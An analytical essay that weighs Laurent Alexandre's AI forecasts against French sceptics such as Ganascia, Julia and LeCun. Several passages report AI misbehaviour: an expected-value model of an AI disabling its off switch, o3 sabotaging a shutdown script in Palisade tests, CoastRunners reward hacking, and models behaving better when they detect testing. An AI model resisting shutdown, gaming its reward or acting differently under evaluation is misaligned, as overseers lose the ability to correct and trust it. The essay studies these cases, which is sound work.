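When Alexandre spoke to politicians, he put France's decline first. On 19 June 2023 he spoke at a Paris conference held by the foundation of Identity and Democracy, the European party to which the Rassemblement National then belonged. According to the proceedings, Fondation Patriots for Europe's *Relever le défi de l'intelligence artificielle en Europe* (2025), he said that France would be "the Zimbabwe of 2080" if it missed the turn to AI. French output per person is roughly twenty times Zimbabwe's, so taken literally this means a fall of about 5% a year for 57 years. The claim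 is slightly less absurd if it is relative, with France standing still while the leading countries grow by 5% a year.

As evidence, he cited France's research spending, which was 2.2% of national income, compared with 3.1% in the United States and Germany. He also said that a very good AI specialist at a French public institute earned less than 4,000 euros a month, while the top French experts on language models earned at least a million euros a year. He thought France could still catch up if it worked hard. In an interview with *Revue Politique et Parlementaire*, *L'Europe face à l'intelligence artificielle*, he again urged politicians to catch up for the sake of future generations. He was gloomier by the time of *Ne faites plus d'études* in 2025, and de Pape summarised his view as being that Europe was heading for "irreversible marginalisation" and digital colonisation.

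In a November 2026 interview, Alexandre described AI as an intelligent species that could become far superior to humanity, and said that how to live with it was a fundamental question. Loss of control had become more urgent for him, but he still spent most of the interview on his older themes of unprepared universities and officials.

### An AI with a grievance

According to one reader's summary of the 2017 book, if humans order an AI to obey, it will come to see them as colonisers and revolt, so they should avoid "anti-silicon racism" from the start. Alexandre returned to the idea in 2023, in a passage whose heading called such racism suicidal.

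The comparison with colonised peoples would hold only if an AI had interests that obedience frustrates, and something like resentment towards the people responsible. Colonised peoples had land, customs and plans of their own before anyone conquered them, and they knew who had taken these away.

The alignment argument assumes only that an AI has a goal that conflicts with ours. Suppose a system assigns a value of *V* to finishing its task, people will switch it off with probability *p*, and disabling the switch reduces that value by *c*. The system's expected value is (1 − *p*)*V* if it leaves the switch alone and *V* − *c* if it disables it, so disabling the switch is better for the system whenever *pV* is greater than *c*. With *V* = 100, *p* = 0.1 and *c* = 2, disabling the switch gives 98 and leaving it alone gives 90. The calculation doesn't involve anger, and the result would be the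 same if the system were fond of its users.

Real models do not follow such a simple formula, and their makers can train them to accept being switched off, but this training can fail. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American safety group, gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of maths problems, warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished, and instructed it to allow this. In 7 of 100 runs it sabotaged the shutdown script anyway. The setting was artificial, and training that rewards completed tasks could explain the result without any hostility.

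Alexandre's version is somewhat plausible, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of slaves, colonies and robots that rise up, and a model could act out that story without feeling any resentment. If resentment is the danger, people should loosen the machine's constraints and treat it as a partner, but if the danger is a conflicting goal, doing so would give the system more room to pursue it. In November 2026 Alexandre said that AI should not take decisions without human permission, which is the kind of order that would provoke a revolt by the 2017 reasoning.

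### The race to the abyss

In 2023 Alexandre wrote that technological moratoria would not hold, and he headed another passage "The Nash equilibrium of the race to the abyss". A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing course alone. Take two blocs that can each race to build stronger AI or wait, and give each outcome an invented value for one of them:

| | The other waits | The other races |
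|---|---|---|
| We wait | 3 | 1 |
| We race | 4 | 2 |

Each bloc does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. With these values, a moratorium collapses as soon as either side can cheat.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the risk of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put that risk above 10% within the next decade. He added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

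Suppose that racing, by one bloc or both, carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs everyone 20 points. The table becomes:

| | The other waits | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| We wait | 3 | −1.1 |
| We race | 1.6 | −0.2 |

Now a bloc that expects the other to wait also prefers to wait. A pact can hold if each side can check on the other, though a bloc that expects cheating will still race. If a second racer adds a separate 10% risk, racing against another racer is worth about −2.2, and waiting is better even when the other bloc races. With these values, if the other bloc waits, racing is worse than waiting once the risk passes about 4%.

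Alexandre's confidence that moratoria must fail depends partly on how seriously governments take the risk of catastrophe, and in 2023 he did not encourage them to take it very seriously. In his June speech to the Fondation Patriots for Europe, he mentioned the 22-word statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He named only two of its signatories, Altman and Bill Gates, and called them among the world's best AI experts. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who founded modern deep learning, had also signed it. Alexandre then told the audience that the world had entered a phase of "hysteria" that made reasonable debate difficult, and that AI was inevitable.

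By 2026 the French press was discussing the estimate seriously. On 10 September Alexandre was one of five contributors to Atlantico's *10% de chances d'être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète* (2026), a round table on the Anthropic warnings. Two months later he named limits that people might impose on AI. This is very different from complaining of hysteria, although he gave no probability of his own for extinction.

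### From 2100 to 2027

Surveys of AI researchers give a standard for judging Alexandre's dates. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined estimate was a 50% chance by 2061. A 2022 survey put the date for even odds at about 2060. In October 2023 the team asked 2,778 researchers, whose combined estimate was a 50% chance by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. AI companies expected much faster progress. In March 2025 Anthropic told the American government to expect systems that match Nobel prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027.

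| When | What Alexandre expected | What specialists expected |
|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | General AI not before 2100 (second-hand) | Even odds by 2061 (2016 survey) |
| 2017 | The IQ people need to compete with AI could rise steeply from the 2030s | Even odds by 2061 (2016 survey) |
| 2023, in the book | Humanity's survival at risk after 2060 | Even odds by about 2060 (2022 survey) |
| June 2023, in a speech | General AI probably a few years away; superintelligence before 2032, citing Altman | Even odds by 2047 (October 2023 survey) |
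| November 2026 | AI surpasses all or almost all humans in 2027; superintelligence during the next presidential term | Nobel-level systems by early 2027 (Anthropic, March 2025) |

The 2100 date deserves little weight because it comes from an online forum comment that cites none of Alexandre's writing. It is, however, compatible with what he wrote in 2017, because narrow programs can take people's jobs without being generally intelligent.

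His two positions of 2023 are much harder to reconcile. In the book, the chapter on the danger to humanity is in a part headed "After 2060", and the school that makes every child as intelligent as ChatGPT also arrives in 2060. In the speech, general AI was only a few years away. If superintelligence arrived by 2032, the dangerous period would begin almost thirty years earlier than in the book, before the school meant to prepare children for it existed.

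He also made his sources sound surer than they were. He said Altman had the "absolute conviction" that superintelligence would arrive before 2032. A month earlier, Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI had written that it was "conceivable" for AI to exceed experts in most fields within ten years. Alexandre told the same audience that experts favoured the scenario in which AI surpasses humans in every respect. That was fair if he meant eventually, but the latest survey put the date for even odds almost four decades away. He was right about the direction of expert opinion, since the next survey brought that date forward by about 13 years.

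By November 2026 Alexandre's forecast was close to those of the AI labs. Specialists at these companies know unreleased systems better than outsiders do, but people who expect superintelligence soon are more likely to take jobs there, and the companies profit when investors believe them. The specialists' agreement supports Alexandre's forecast, but less strongly than agreement from people with nothing to gain would.

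The wording of the 2027 forecast also varies. Colombain quotes Alexandre as saying that AI will surpass the intelligence of all humans, but elsewhere in the interview the wording is "almost all". The difference matters because, by Alexandre's own figures, AI had already passed almost everybody in 2023, when he put GPT-4's verbal IQ above that of 99.989% of the French. (He said this left 20,000 French people ahead of it, but in a population of 68 million it leaves about 7,500.) Surpassing all humans is close to superintelligence, and Alexandre has not named a test that would settle whether it has happened by the end of 2027.

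### Forecasts that have come due

Several of the predictions in Alexandre's June 2023 speech had short deadlines. He said Gates had predicted that by 2025 parents would no longer rely on teachers to teach their children to read, because AI would do it better. In 2025, French children still learned to read from teachers. Gates had actually predicted that within 18 months AI would work as a teacher's aide and give feedback on writing.

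He also said that robots running GPT-4 and GPT-5 would go on sale in early autumn 2023. The manufacturer was presumably 1X, a Norwegian company backed by OpenAI's fund. 1X did not open orders for its household robot until October 2025, two months after the release of GPT-5.

In the 2023 book, Alexandre predicted that GPT-5 would cause a social crisis, which it did not, and that it would be more intelligent than 80% of the French. The second prediction makes little sense given the score he gave GPT-4, unless one figure referred to verbal ability and the other to something wider.

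He has been much more accurate about what software can do. In June 2023 he rejected the idea that AI would soon reach a limit, and by April 2026 he could tell members of parliament that it surpassed experts at coding. In November he pointed to mathematics, where researchers had said that AI would never solve high-level problems. By then it had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

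Olivier Rey, his opponent in the 2023 debate, had used mathematics to show the opposite. He said he had asked ChatGPT for Fermat's "medium theorem", which does not exist. The chatbot replied that a prime number always lies strictly between two consecutive integers, which is impossible because no integer lies between them. Rey expected GPT-5 to correct this mistake and make new ones. Alexandre now says that such hallucinations, or made-up answers, are disappearing. Even a low rate matters in the schools he wants to rebuild around AI, because pupils find it hard to notice mistakes.

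In most of his failed forecasts, Alexandre assumed that schools, factories and voters would change as fast as AI models. That is a reason to take his 2027 date more seriously as a forecast of what AI will be able to do than of how French people will live that year.

### Is he an alarmist?

Commentators often call Alexandre an alarmist. The word fits his warnings about French decline, since "the Zimbabwe of 2080" is meant to frighten. But he has been calmer about extinction than the people who build AI systems. His 2023 book placed the mortal danger after 2060, whereas a 10% risk within ten years of September 2026 means danger before the end of 2036.

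Alexandre is optimistic about much else. He expects AI to solve the ecological crisis and thinks rising seas will be easy to manage. Agence Europe's reviewer thought the scenarios in his book brought out the dangers of AI "despite the author's optimism".

In his chapter on the climate, "2100: we are not going to roast!", Alexandre reminds readers that none of the predicted ends of the world has happened and that there are many fanciful forecasts. A sceptic could use the same argument against his warnings about AI. The argument is weak in both cases, because any species still alive to check past predictions of its extinction will find that they all failed.

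### Is he an accelerationist?

There is a strong case for calling Alexandre an accelerationist in 2023, meaning someone who wants AI developed faster, usually because falling behind seems worse than the dangers of speed. He told the Fondation Patriots for Europe conference that "we must gallop, we have no choice". He said banning AI would leave French children with Mandarin as their first language and French as an optional regional one. He wanted children to spend at least an hour a day on GPT-4, and called for a "psychological and moral rearmament" in favour of progress, against a left he considered hostile to growth and science.

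Even Rey accepted much of this. He compared a country that stays out of AI to nineteenth-century China, which European powers defeated and humiliated, and he agreed that France had no choice but to take part. He disagreed about what would happen to people in the process. Rey thought that children should grow up largely without AI so that they would learn to think for themselves before using it. Alexandre answered that he wanted a broad general education alongside technical skill, and that narrow specialists would be the first to be displaced.

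The speech is less clear on enhancement. Alexandre said that superintelligence would justify brain implants, but in the published proceedings he also says that "neuro-augmentation" is not a viable solution for humanity's future. That contradicts his op-ed, which said people would have no choice but to enhance their brains. The proceedings were edited, so the wording may not be exactly what he said.

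Most of what he asked for would make France *use* AI faster. If every French office adopted a chatbot tomorrow, its American maker would earn more, but superintelligence would arrive at about the same time. His calls for more research money, and for keeping the best French specialists in French companies, come closer to speeding up AI development, because another serious competitor could push everyone to hurry. He treats the speed of the leading labs as a given. Someone who expects superintelligence late, as he may have done before ChatGPT, can favour rapid adoption without much risk, but the same advice is far more dangerous if superintelligence arrives in the next few years.

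His views have changed since then, though less than his tone has. In 2017 he already wrote that humanity would have to set a maximum speed for deploying AI, and doubted that it could, because people would want the benefits. In November 2026 he proposed his limits on self-improvement and on decisions without human permission. He thought that AI might rationally govern better than politicians, but that handing it power would be extremely dangerous. He does not simply want more speed, since he would limit self-improvement, which is the fastest route to superintelligence.

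These remarks came in an interview about *IA, la présidentielle de la dernière chance*, which Buchet-Chastel published ahead of the 2027 election. Alexandre sees that election as the "last chance" because he expects superintelligence to arrive during the next president's term, which runs from May 2027 to May 2032. Besides dismissing senior civil servants, he wants to replace the ministers, prefects, ambassadors and heads of regional education authorities. He also wants universities to train students to work with AI agents, and complains that nobody tells young people which jobs to prepare for.

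Better-informed officials would help with much of this. A minister who has never used an AI agent will probably write poor rules for one and struggle to judge what a supplier is selling. But the systems that might improve themselves are mostly in California and China, where French officials have no authority. A limit on self-improvement would also have to define the term, since AI companies already use their models to write code for the next ones. Regulators would have to decide how much of that work a human must check, and they would need access to the laboratories to find out whether the companies complied.

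France has a share in one law that applies to American companies, the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its code of practice lists loss of control among them. It is the most practical instrument a French president has for pursuing the limits Alexandre now proposes, though in 2023 he asked whether the Union protected France or weighed it down in the technological struggle.

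## The scientists' answer that AI is a tool and not a rival

Alexandre now proposes limits on self-improving AI. Such limits are worth making law only if AI can become more than a tool that its makers control. Ganascia, Julia and LeCun have all told the public to worry less about that possibility. They argued mainly against Silicon Valley and Hollywood, so one can judge their arguments without reference to Alexandre. They also disagree with one another more than newspaper readers might guess. LeCun, for instance, expects machines to surpass people one day.

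### Ganascia on extrapolation

Many of the forecasts that Ganascia (2017) attacked in *Le mythe de la Singularité* start from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The law has held up well. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Doubling every two years would bring that to 77 billion by 2021, when Apple sold a chip with 57 billion.

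Ganascia replies that Moore's law only describes the chip industry's past progress, and that no law of physics requires that progress to continue. Projecting it forward indefinitely is like expecting a ten-year-old who is 1.40 metres tall and grows six centimetres a year to be 3.20 metres tall at forty. Ganascia adds that computing power is not intelligence, so even endless growth in power would not guarantee a superhuman mind. If he is right, nobody can predict the date of the singularity from trends in chip performance.

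Leroux and Larivée, who build on his book, add that two of the people who draw such charts contradicted each other in 2022. The head of Nvidia announced that Moore's law was over, and a few days later the head of Intel announced that it was alive. Each was presenting new chips at the time. In *Will AI solve biology?*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette finds the same kind of reasoning in Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects AI to solve most biological problems within five years. Brette objects to extending the line of past progress until AI exceeds human intelligence everywhere, and to the argument that AI will solve biology because it has already solved problems that everyone thought it couldn't.

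This argument bears on Alexandre's claim that AI will surpass people, and it works well against his IQ figures, which gave ChatGPT three more points every month. But a forecaster can start from what AI models can do instead of from transistors. In March 2025 the evaluation group METR measured models by the length of the software tasks they could complete half of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. That length had doubled about every seven months for six years, and the best model had reached about an hour. At that rate, it would reach about two hours and 25 minutes by November 2025. METR's estimate for Anthropic's best model that month was four hours and 49 minutes, with a wide margin of error.

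One accurate forecast doesn't prove that a trend will continue, and Ganascia could fairly say that the next forecast may fail. But his argument gives no reason to expect a slowdown at any particular time, so it doesn't rule out superhuman AI arriving soon.

### Machines without a will

Ganascia answers the fear of losing control of AI by distinguishing two meanings of autonomy. Engineers call a machine autonomous when it acts on what its sensors detect without human intervention. Philosophers since Kant have called people autonomous when they choose the rules they live by. A guided missile steers itself, but someone else decided to attack. Ganascia argues that machines have only the engineers' kind of autonomy, and that they would need purposes of their own to rebel.

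This is a good reply to Alexandre's 2017 book, in which AI has free will and might come to resent its colonisers, but it doesn't help with a machine that has a badly chosen goal. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It rammed other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. It did this without any will to disobey, because its designers had rewarded it for points when they wanted it to race.

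Nobody lost anything in the lagoon, but a far more capable system managing a power grid could follow a bad instruction just as literally and harm people. A machine needs neither a will nor consciousness to outperform people, so a proof that machines can never have either would show only that they can't rebel in the human sense. They might still take over most paid work, or do great harm while pursuing a goal that somebody gave them.

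### Julia and the hammer

According to its blurb, Luc Julia's *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist") (2019) offers a different view to readers who fear that "nasty robots" will seize power. Julia blames an "immense misunderstanding" that dates from the Dartmouth conference of 1956. The journalist Colombain (2019), in *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas et la voiture autonome n'existera jamais*, explains that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky chose the phrase "artificial intelligence" to attract research money. Julia told ActuIA, an AI news site, that he would rather speak of "augmented intelligence", which he contrasted with the Hollywood kind.

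He argues that people write the algorithms and choose the data, so a system can only apply what they have put into it and cannot invent or decide anything for itself. In interviews he compares AI to a hammer, which can drive a nail or break a skull depending on who holds it. If he is right, AI will not surpass people in general or escape their control, and people need no enhancement beyond good tools.

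Whether AI "exists" depends on what its builders were trying to make. In *IA, quo vadis ?* (2025), the philosopher Daniel Andler and the cognitive scientist Mehdi Khamassi distinguish two aims that AI researchers have had since the 1950s. One is to make synthetic intelligence, which, like a synthetic version of a natural substance, would be identical to the original in everything but its origin. The other is to make an ersatz, a substitute that does the same job but may differ in every other way. Julia can reasonably say that synthetic intelligence does not exist. But an employer choosing between a translator and a program needs only the ersatz, and in some jobs the ersatz is better than the original.

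There was already evidence against Julia's premise when he published. In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that had been given the rules but no human games. After playing against itself for three days, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. People had built in the rules and a method of learning, but not the strategy. Professional players have since studied such programs to improve their own game.

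Language models are even harder to describe as collections of human instructions. Andler and Khamassi, themselves sceptics, write that nobody today can fully explain how these models do what they do, including the people who invented and build them. The hammer comparison also fails for AI agents. A carpenter decides on every blow, but someone who asks an agent to fix a bug in a program specifies the result and leaves the steps to the agent.

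### Julia at the Senate

On 18 June 2025 Julia testified before the Senate's economic affairs committee. In its notice to members, the Sénat (2025) introduced him as the designer of Siri, a specialist in AI and Renault's scientific director. That summer Thibaut Giraud, a philosopher who makes popular videos under the name Monsieur Phi, published a long and scathing correction of the testimony.

Julia had been saying for some time that a Hong Kong study had found ChatGPT's answers relevant only 64% of the time, and this was one of the claims Giraud criticised. Yejin Bang and colleagues, who published the study in February 2023, had tested one of the earliest public versions of ChatGPT on ten kinds of reasoning problem. It solved 63.41% on average. That was a fair result for a chatbot at the time, but it did not measure how often ChatGPT's answers in general were relevant. By June 2025 OpenAI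 had replaced the model several times, so senators who took the figure as current would have thought the technology much weaker than it was.

Critics also questioned Julia's reputation as a co-creator of Siri, which interviewers had often repeated, as in Welcome to the Jungle's *The One Who Co-created Siri* (2020). According to Renault Group's *Luc Julia, world-renowned expert in Artificial Intelligence, joins Groupe Renault*, he and a friend filed the patents for what became Siri in 1997, and he presented a forerunner called "The Assistant" in 1999. Dag Kittlaus, Adam Cheyer and Tom Gruber founded the company Siri in 2007, Apple bought it in 2010, and Julia worked on the product at Apple after that. It seems fair to call his early work a forerunner of Siri, but generous to call him its designer. A larger role in Siri would not make his argument about what machines can do any better.

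Giraud disagrees with Julia about more than one outdated figure. He opens his book *La Parole aux machines* (2025) by claiming that humans have lost their monopoly on language. In *Robots parleurs*, a review of the book, Anselin (2026) writes that the new systems seem to build an internal representation of what they are talking about, and do not repeat learned fragments of text at random.

An experiment with the board game Othello gives an example of such a representation. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on game records, written as lists of squares, without giving it the rules or any indication that there was a board. It learned to choose a legal move more than 99.9% of the time. The researchers then trained a second program to identify what was on each square from the model's internal activity alone, and its error rate was below 2%. When they changed that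 activity to flip a disc from black to white, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board.

The model had therefore formed a representation of the board, which nobody had described to it, and used it to choose its moves. Othello has only 64 squares, so the experiment can't show how well a chatbot represents a marriage or a tax system. But it does show that learning to predict the next item in a list can produce more than recombined quotations.

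### LeCun on the drive to dominate

LeCun does not object to the idea of superhuman machines. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that "intelligence per se does not generate the drive for domination". They argued that humans compete for rank because they descend from social animals that benefited from it. They also noted that many brilliant people have no wish to command anyone and that many rulers are not brilliant. On this view, engineers can build intelligent machines without giving them a desire to dominate.

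This answers Alexandre's comparison with the Neanderthals but not the switch-off problem. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised that problem with LeCun in an online exchange the same year, using the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. LeCun replied that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal and no safeguards, and that competent ones would also keep a way to change the goal when the machine misbehaved.

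Changing the goal is the difficult part. A machine pursuing one goal is less likely to achieve it if people replace it with another, so the machine may have a reason to resist that change as well as being switched off. LeCun expects engineers to solve such problems in weak machines long before they build strong ones, as they did with aircraft engines. That may happen, but an AI system, unlike an engine, could detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. According to HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, LeCun said at a Paris conference in February 2025 that future AI needs, among other things, to be controllable and "safe by design". He and the people he considers alarmists agree that this work is necessary but disagree about how hard it will be.

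LeCun also answers Alexandre's case for enhancement by comparing life with superhuman AI to managing a staff of people smarter than oneself, as many ministers and company directors already do without brain implants. The comparison is reassuring only if the AI does what people want.

### LeCun on what text cannot teach

LeCun's other argument, made at the same conference, is that "we are never going to reach human intelligence by training AI on text alone." He pointed out that a four-year-old has seen more data than the largest language models. The optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying roughly one byte per second. Over four years, or about 16,000 waking hours (57.6 million seconds), they carry 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A very large model of early 2025 had trained on some 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, at about 3 bytes each. This makes 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, so the child has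 seen about a quarter more data.

But bytes are a poor measure of how much someone can learn. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives as many bytes as one who watches a cook. Children blind from birth receive almost nothing through the optic nerve and still grow up to reason as well as anyone else.

LeCun thinks language models lack a world model, an internal simulation that lets a system predict what will happen if it acts. Jean Ponce, a computer scientist at the École normale supérieure who has worked with him on the idea, explained it to members of parliament in April 2026. According to Opecst's *Où va l'IA ?* (2026), the record of a hearing at parliament's office for science and technology, Ponce gave the example of a stone falling under gravity. He added that the idea dates from the 1990s and that LeCun has made it his main project since leaving Meta to found the company AMI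 Labs.

LeCun's method is to predict an abstraction of what comes next and ignore the details. Suppose *x* is a film clip of a street and *y* is the next second of it. No program can predict how every leaf will move, and no driver needs to know. An encoder *f* therefore turns each clip into a short list of numbers, and a predictor *g* tries to get from one list to the other. Training reduces the error

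‖*g*(*f*(*x*)) − *f*(*y*)‖²

An obvious flaw in this method is that an encoder could reduce the error to zero by turning every clip into the same list, and would learn nothing. Much of the work goes into preventing that. In June 2025 Meta published a model of this kind, V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then guide a robot arm in laboratories absent from its training data, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. Ponce mentioned some interesting results on relatively simple robot tasks, and thought it was too early to know whether the promises would come true.

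LeCun has a further objection to systems that write one word after another. If each token has a probability *e* of sending the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability

*P* = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With one error per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. On these assumptions, a language model would almost never write a long proof correctly.

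But recent models can recover from mistakes. Patrick Pérez, who runs the Paris laboratory Kyutai, told the Opecst hearing that models now take time before they answer, break hard questions into simpler ones and use outside tools. A model that checks its work can discard a faulty step. If a proof checker can verify its answers, the model can also try again after a failure. Even with only a 1% chance of success per attempt, 500 independent attempts will include at least one success more than 99% of the time.

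### Three predictions and what happened

In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if you push a table, an object on it moves too, and that no text in the world explains this. He said a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, answered the question easily. Most of its training data ended in September 2021, before the interview, so it had not learned the answer from people discussing LeCun's example. Texts about spilled coffee and earthquakes apparently contain enough physics to answer it.

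LeCun's claim that text alone will never produce human intelligence is now hard to test, because the leading laboratories no longer rely only on text. Pérez described models that take in sound, images and three-dimensional scans. Even if LeCun is right about text, his warning would not apply to the systems in use.

Alexandre Sabatou, a member of parliament who helped write Opecst's November 2024 report, recalled at the 2026 hearing that LeCun had also forecast much smaller advances in the coming years. LeCun had compared AI research to digging and said the diggers would eventually hit granite. Yoshua Bengio, however, had told the same inquiry that artificial general intelligence could arrive very soon.

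AI progress had not stalled by the end of 2026. Pérez told Sabatou that in one year language models had gone from primary-school to university level in some fields, and that coding agents had transformed software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes submitted per developer doubled, and the share that colleagues later reversed did not rise. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026).

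Mathematics is the clearest test of Julia's premise, because nobody can build the solution to an unsolved problem into a machine. In October 2026 OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026). The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Sceptics are right that such models still make mistakes, but the models now do some research that few people could do.

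In December, Anthropic posted a proof by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had tried to solve for decades. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that an internal model had found the argument and that proof checkers had accepted a formal version. The problem was whether every operator of a certain kind leaves some part of its space in place, and Claude constructed one that does not. Claude's training data, like a mathematician's education, contained a great deal of human mathematics, but it did not include this example.

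Julia's own prediction was about cars. The headline of Colombain's January 2019 article has him saying that the self-driving car "will never exist". In October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a taxi service to the general public in the Phoenix area with nobody behind the wheel. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

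Taken literally, the prediction failed within two years. Julia has a narrower version about level 5, the engineers' term for a car that can drive anywhere and in any conditions a human could manage. He likes the example of the Place de l'Étoile in Paris, where twelve avenues meet and drivers get through by pushing in. Waymo's cars are at level 4, so they drive themselves only in places and conditions the company has approved. On 11 November 2026 California barred them from its freeways after several had entered a construction closure. Level 5 does not exist, and Julia may be right about it for years to come, but Waymo's cars already compete with taxi drivers in Phoenix.

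### "Stop the denial"

Alexandre continued his quarrel with Julia at the National Assembly on 7 April 2026. In a clip of the hearing that circulated on X, he told members of parliament that they were massively underestimating AI and should "stop the denial". He said Julia's reassurances were out of date, and gave coding as his main example. He thought playing down AI's power was a strategic mistake for people choosing a career and for institutions making policy.

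The hearing was part of an inquiry into AI in education and culture. *Création, diffusion et acquisition des connaissances* (Chudeau and Calvez, 2026) lists Julia as the third witness heard, well before Alexandre, who appeared in a round table with his co-author Babeau and the former education minister Luc Ferry. Roger Chudeau, who chaired the inquiry, took a different tone from Alexandre in his foreword to the report. He rejected both "millenarian technophobia" and "blissful technophilia", and called AI a formidable tool for creation, research and education.

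It is fair to call it "denial" when someone quotes a test from early 2023 as though it still described ChatGPT, but the word doesn't fit French scientists in general. At least two who work in public research took the risk of losing control of AI seriously without relying on Alexandre's view of machine intelligence. Five days before Alexandre spoke, the roboticist Raja Chatila told the Opecst hearing that so-called reasoning models create only "a sort of illusion of reasoning", but he also asked whether humans would always be able to control such systems. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, head of science at the computing institute Inria, listed loss of control among the problems that AI agents raise.

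Chatila's phrase recalls *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper Apple researchers published in June 2025. They gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well with a few discs, but their accuracy collapsed as more were added. A tower of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. Critics pointed out that the longest solutions would exceed the length limit on a model's answer, and that a model could instead write a short program that solves a tower of any height.

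The paper found that models are weak at carrying out long routines by hand, as most people are, but this can't settle whether a model reasons. A proof that a checker accepts is valid whatever produced it, so someone who calls the process an illusion still has to account for the valid proof.

### The charge of marketing

Laurence Devillers, a professor at Sorbonne Université who studies how people interact with machines, is sceptical of the companies selling AI. The headline of her November 2025 interview with DirectIndustry, *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing*, is her own verdict. Other researchers agree. The statistician Michael Jordan, who opened the Paris conference where LeCun spoke, called the race for ever larger models a "Silicon Valley Fever Dream" and said it would first of all make a lot of money for the companies that market it. Ganascia made a similar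 charge in 2017, comparing the industry's prophets of doom to pyromaniac firefighters, who raise the alarm about fires they light themselves.

Besides attracting investors, warning of the danger can make a firm look responsible as well as powerful. Andler and Khamassi compare the pressure on the debate to that exerted when tobacco companies recruited experts, though they consider the uncertainties about AI much deeper. Their example is a 2023 article announcing that artificial general intelligence was already here. They consider the article excellent, and note that one of its two authors was a vice-president at Google and the other had directed research there.

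The sceptics have interests too. HEC Paris observed that LeCun's case against language models came from Meta, which was betting on smart glasses that see what their wearer sees. LeCun now runs a company that sells an alternative to those models. Julia, who works for a carmaker, told the magazine Delano that there was no point in developing "big 'things' like OpenAI" (*There's no point in developing these big 'things' like OpenAI*, 2025). He may well be right that a small model is the better purchase for most companies, but that doesn't settle what large models can do.

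Devillers's charge is a good reason to demand evidence. It explains why companies talk so loudly about superintelligence, and readers should discount a forecast backed only by a chief executive's word. But it doesn't show that such a forecast is false. Bengio, who has never worked for a leading AI company, gives much the same warning as people who work for one, and a computer-checked proof is correct even if the company that publishes it wants to raise money.

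### Solving problems and finding them

Andler and Khamassi credit AI with major advances in predicting the shapes of proteins and with faster, cheaper weather forecasts. They expect it to help most of the natural sciences decisively, and they accept that it will become more powerful still. But they write that it provides tools for professionals, not professionals themselves, and they think the prediction that radiologists will disappear is mistaken.

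Some of Andler and Khamassi's evidence is outdated. They report that ChatGPT, told that five shirts take five hours to dry in the sun, answered that thirty shirts would take thirty hours. It also could not name the only daughter of Laura's mother. The second example comes from 2023, and today's models answer both questions correctly. They also put the average error rate of language models at around 20%, while stressing that it varies enormously with the model, the field and the task. Such an average is little help in deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

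A more durable objection is that language models fail at tasks too unlike the examples they learned from. Andler and Khamassi take this from the French engineer François Chollet, who in 2019 designed a test of small visual puzzles, each with its own rule, so that memorised answers would be useless. GPT-4o solved about 5% of them in 2024. That December OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. Chollet's team has since written harder puzzles. Models do have difficulty with unfamiliar tasks, but the tasks they fail at have changed quickly, and companies can sometimes overcome the difficulty by spending more, as OpenAI did with o3.

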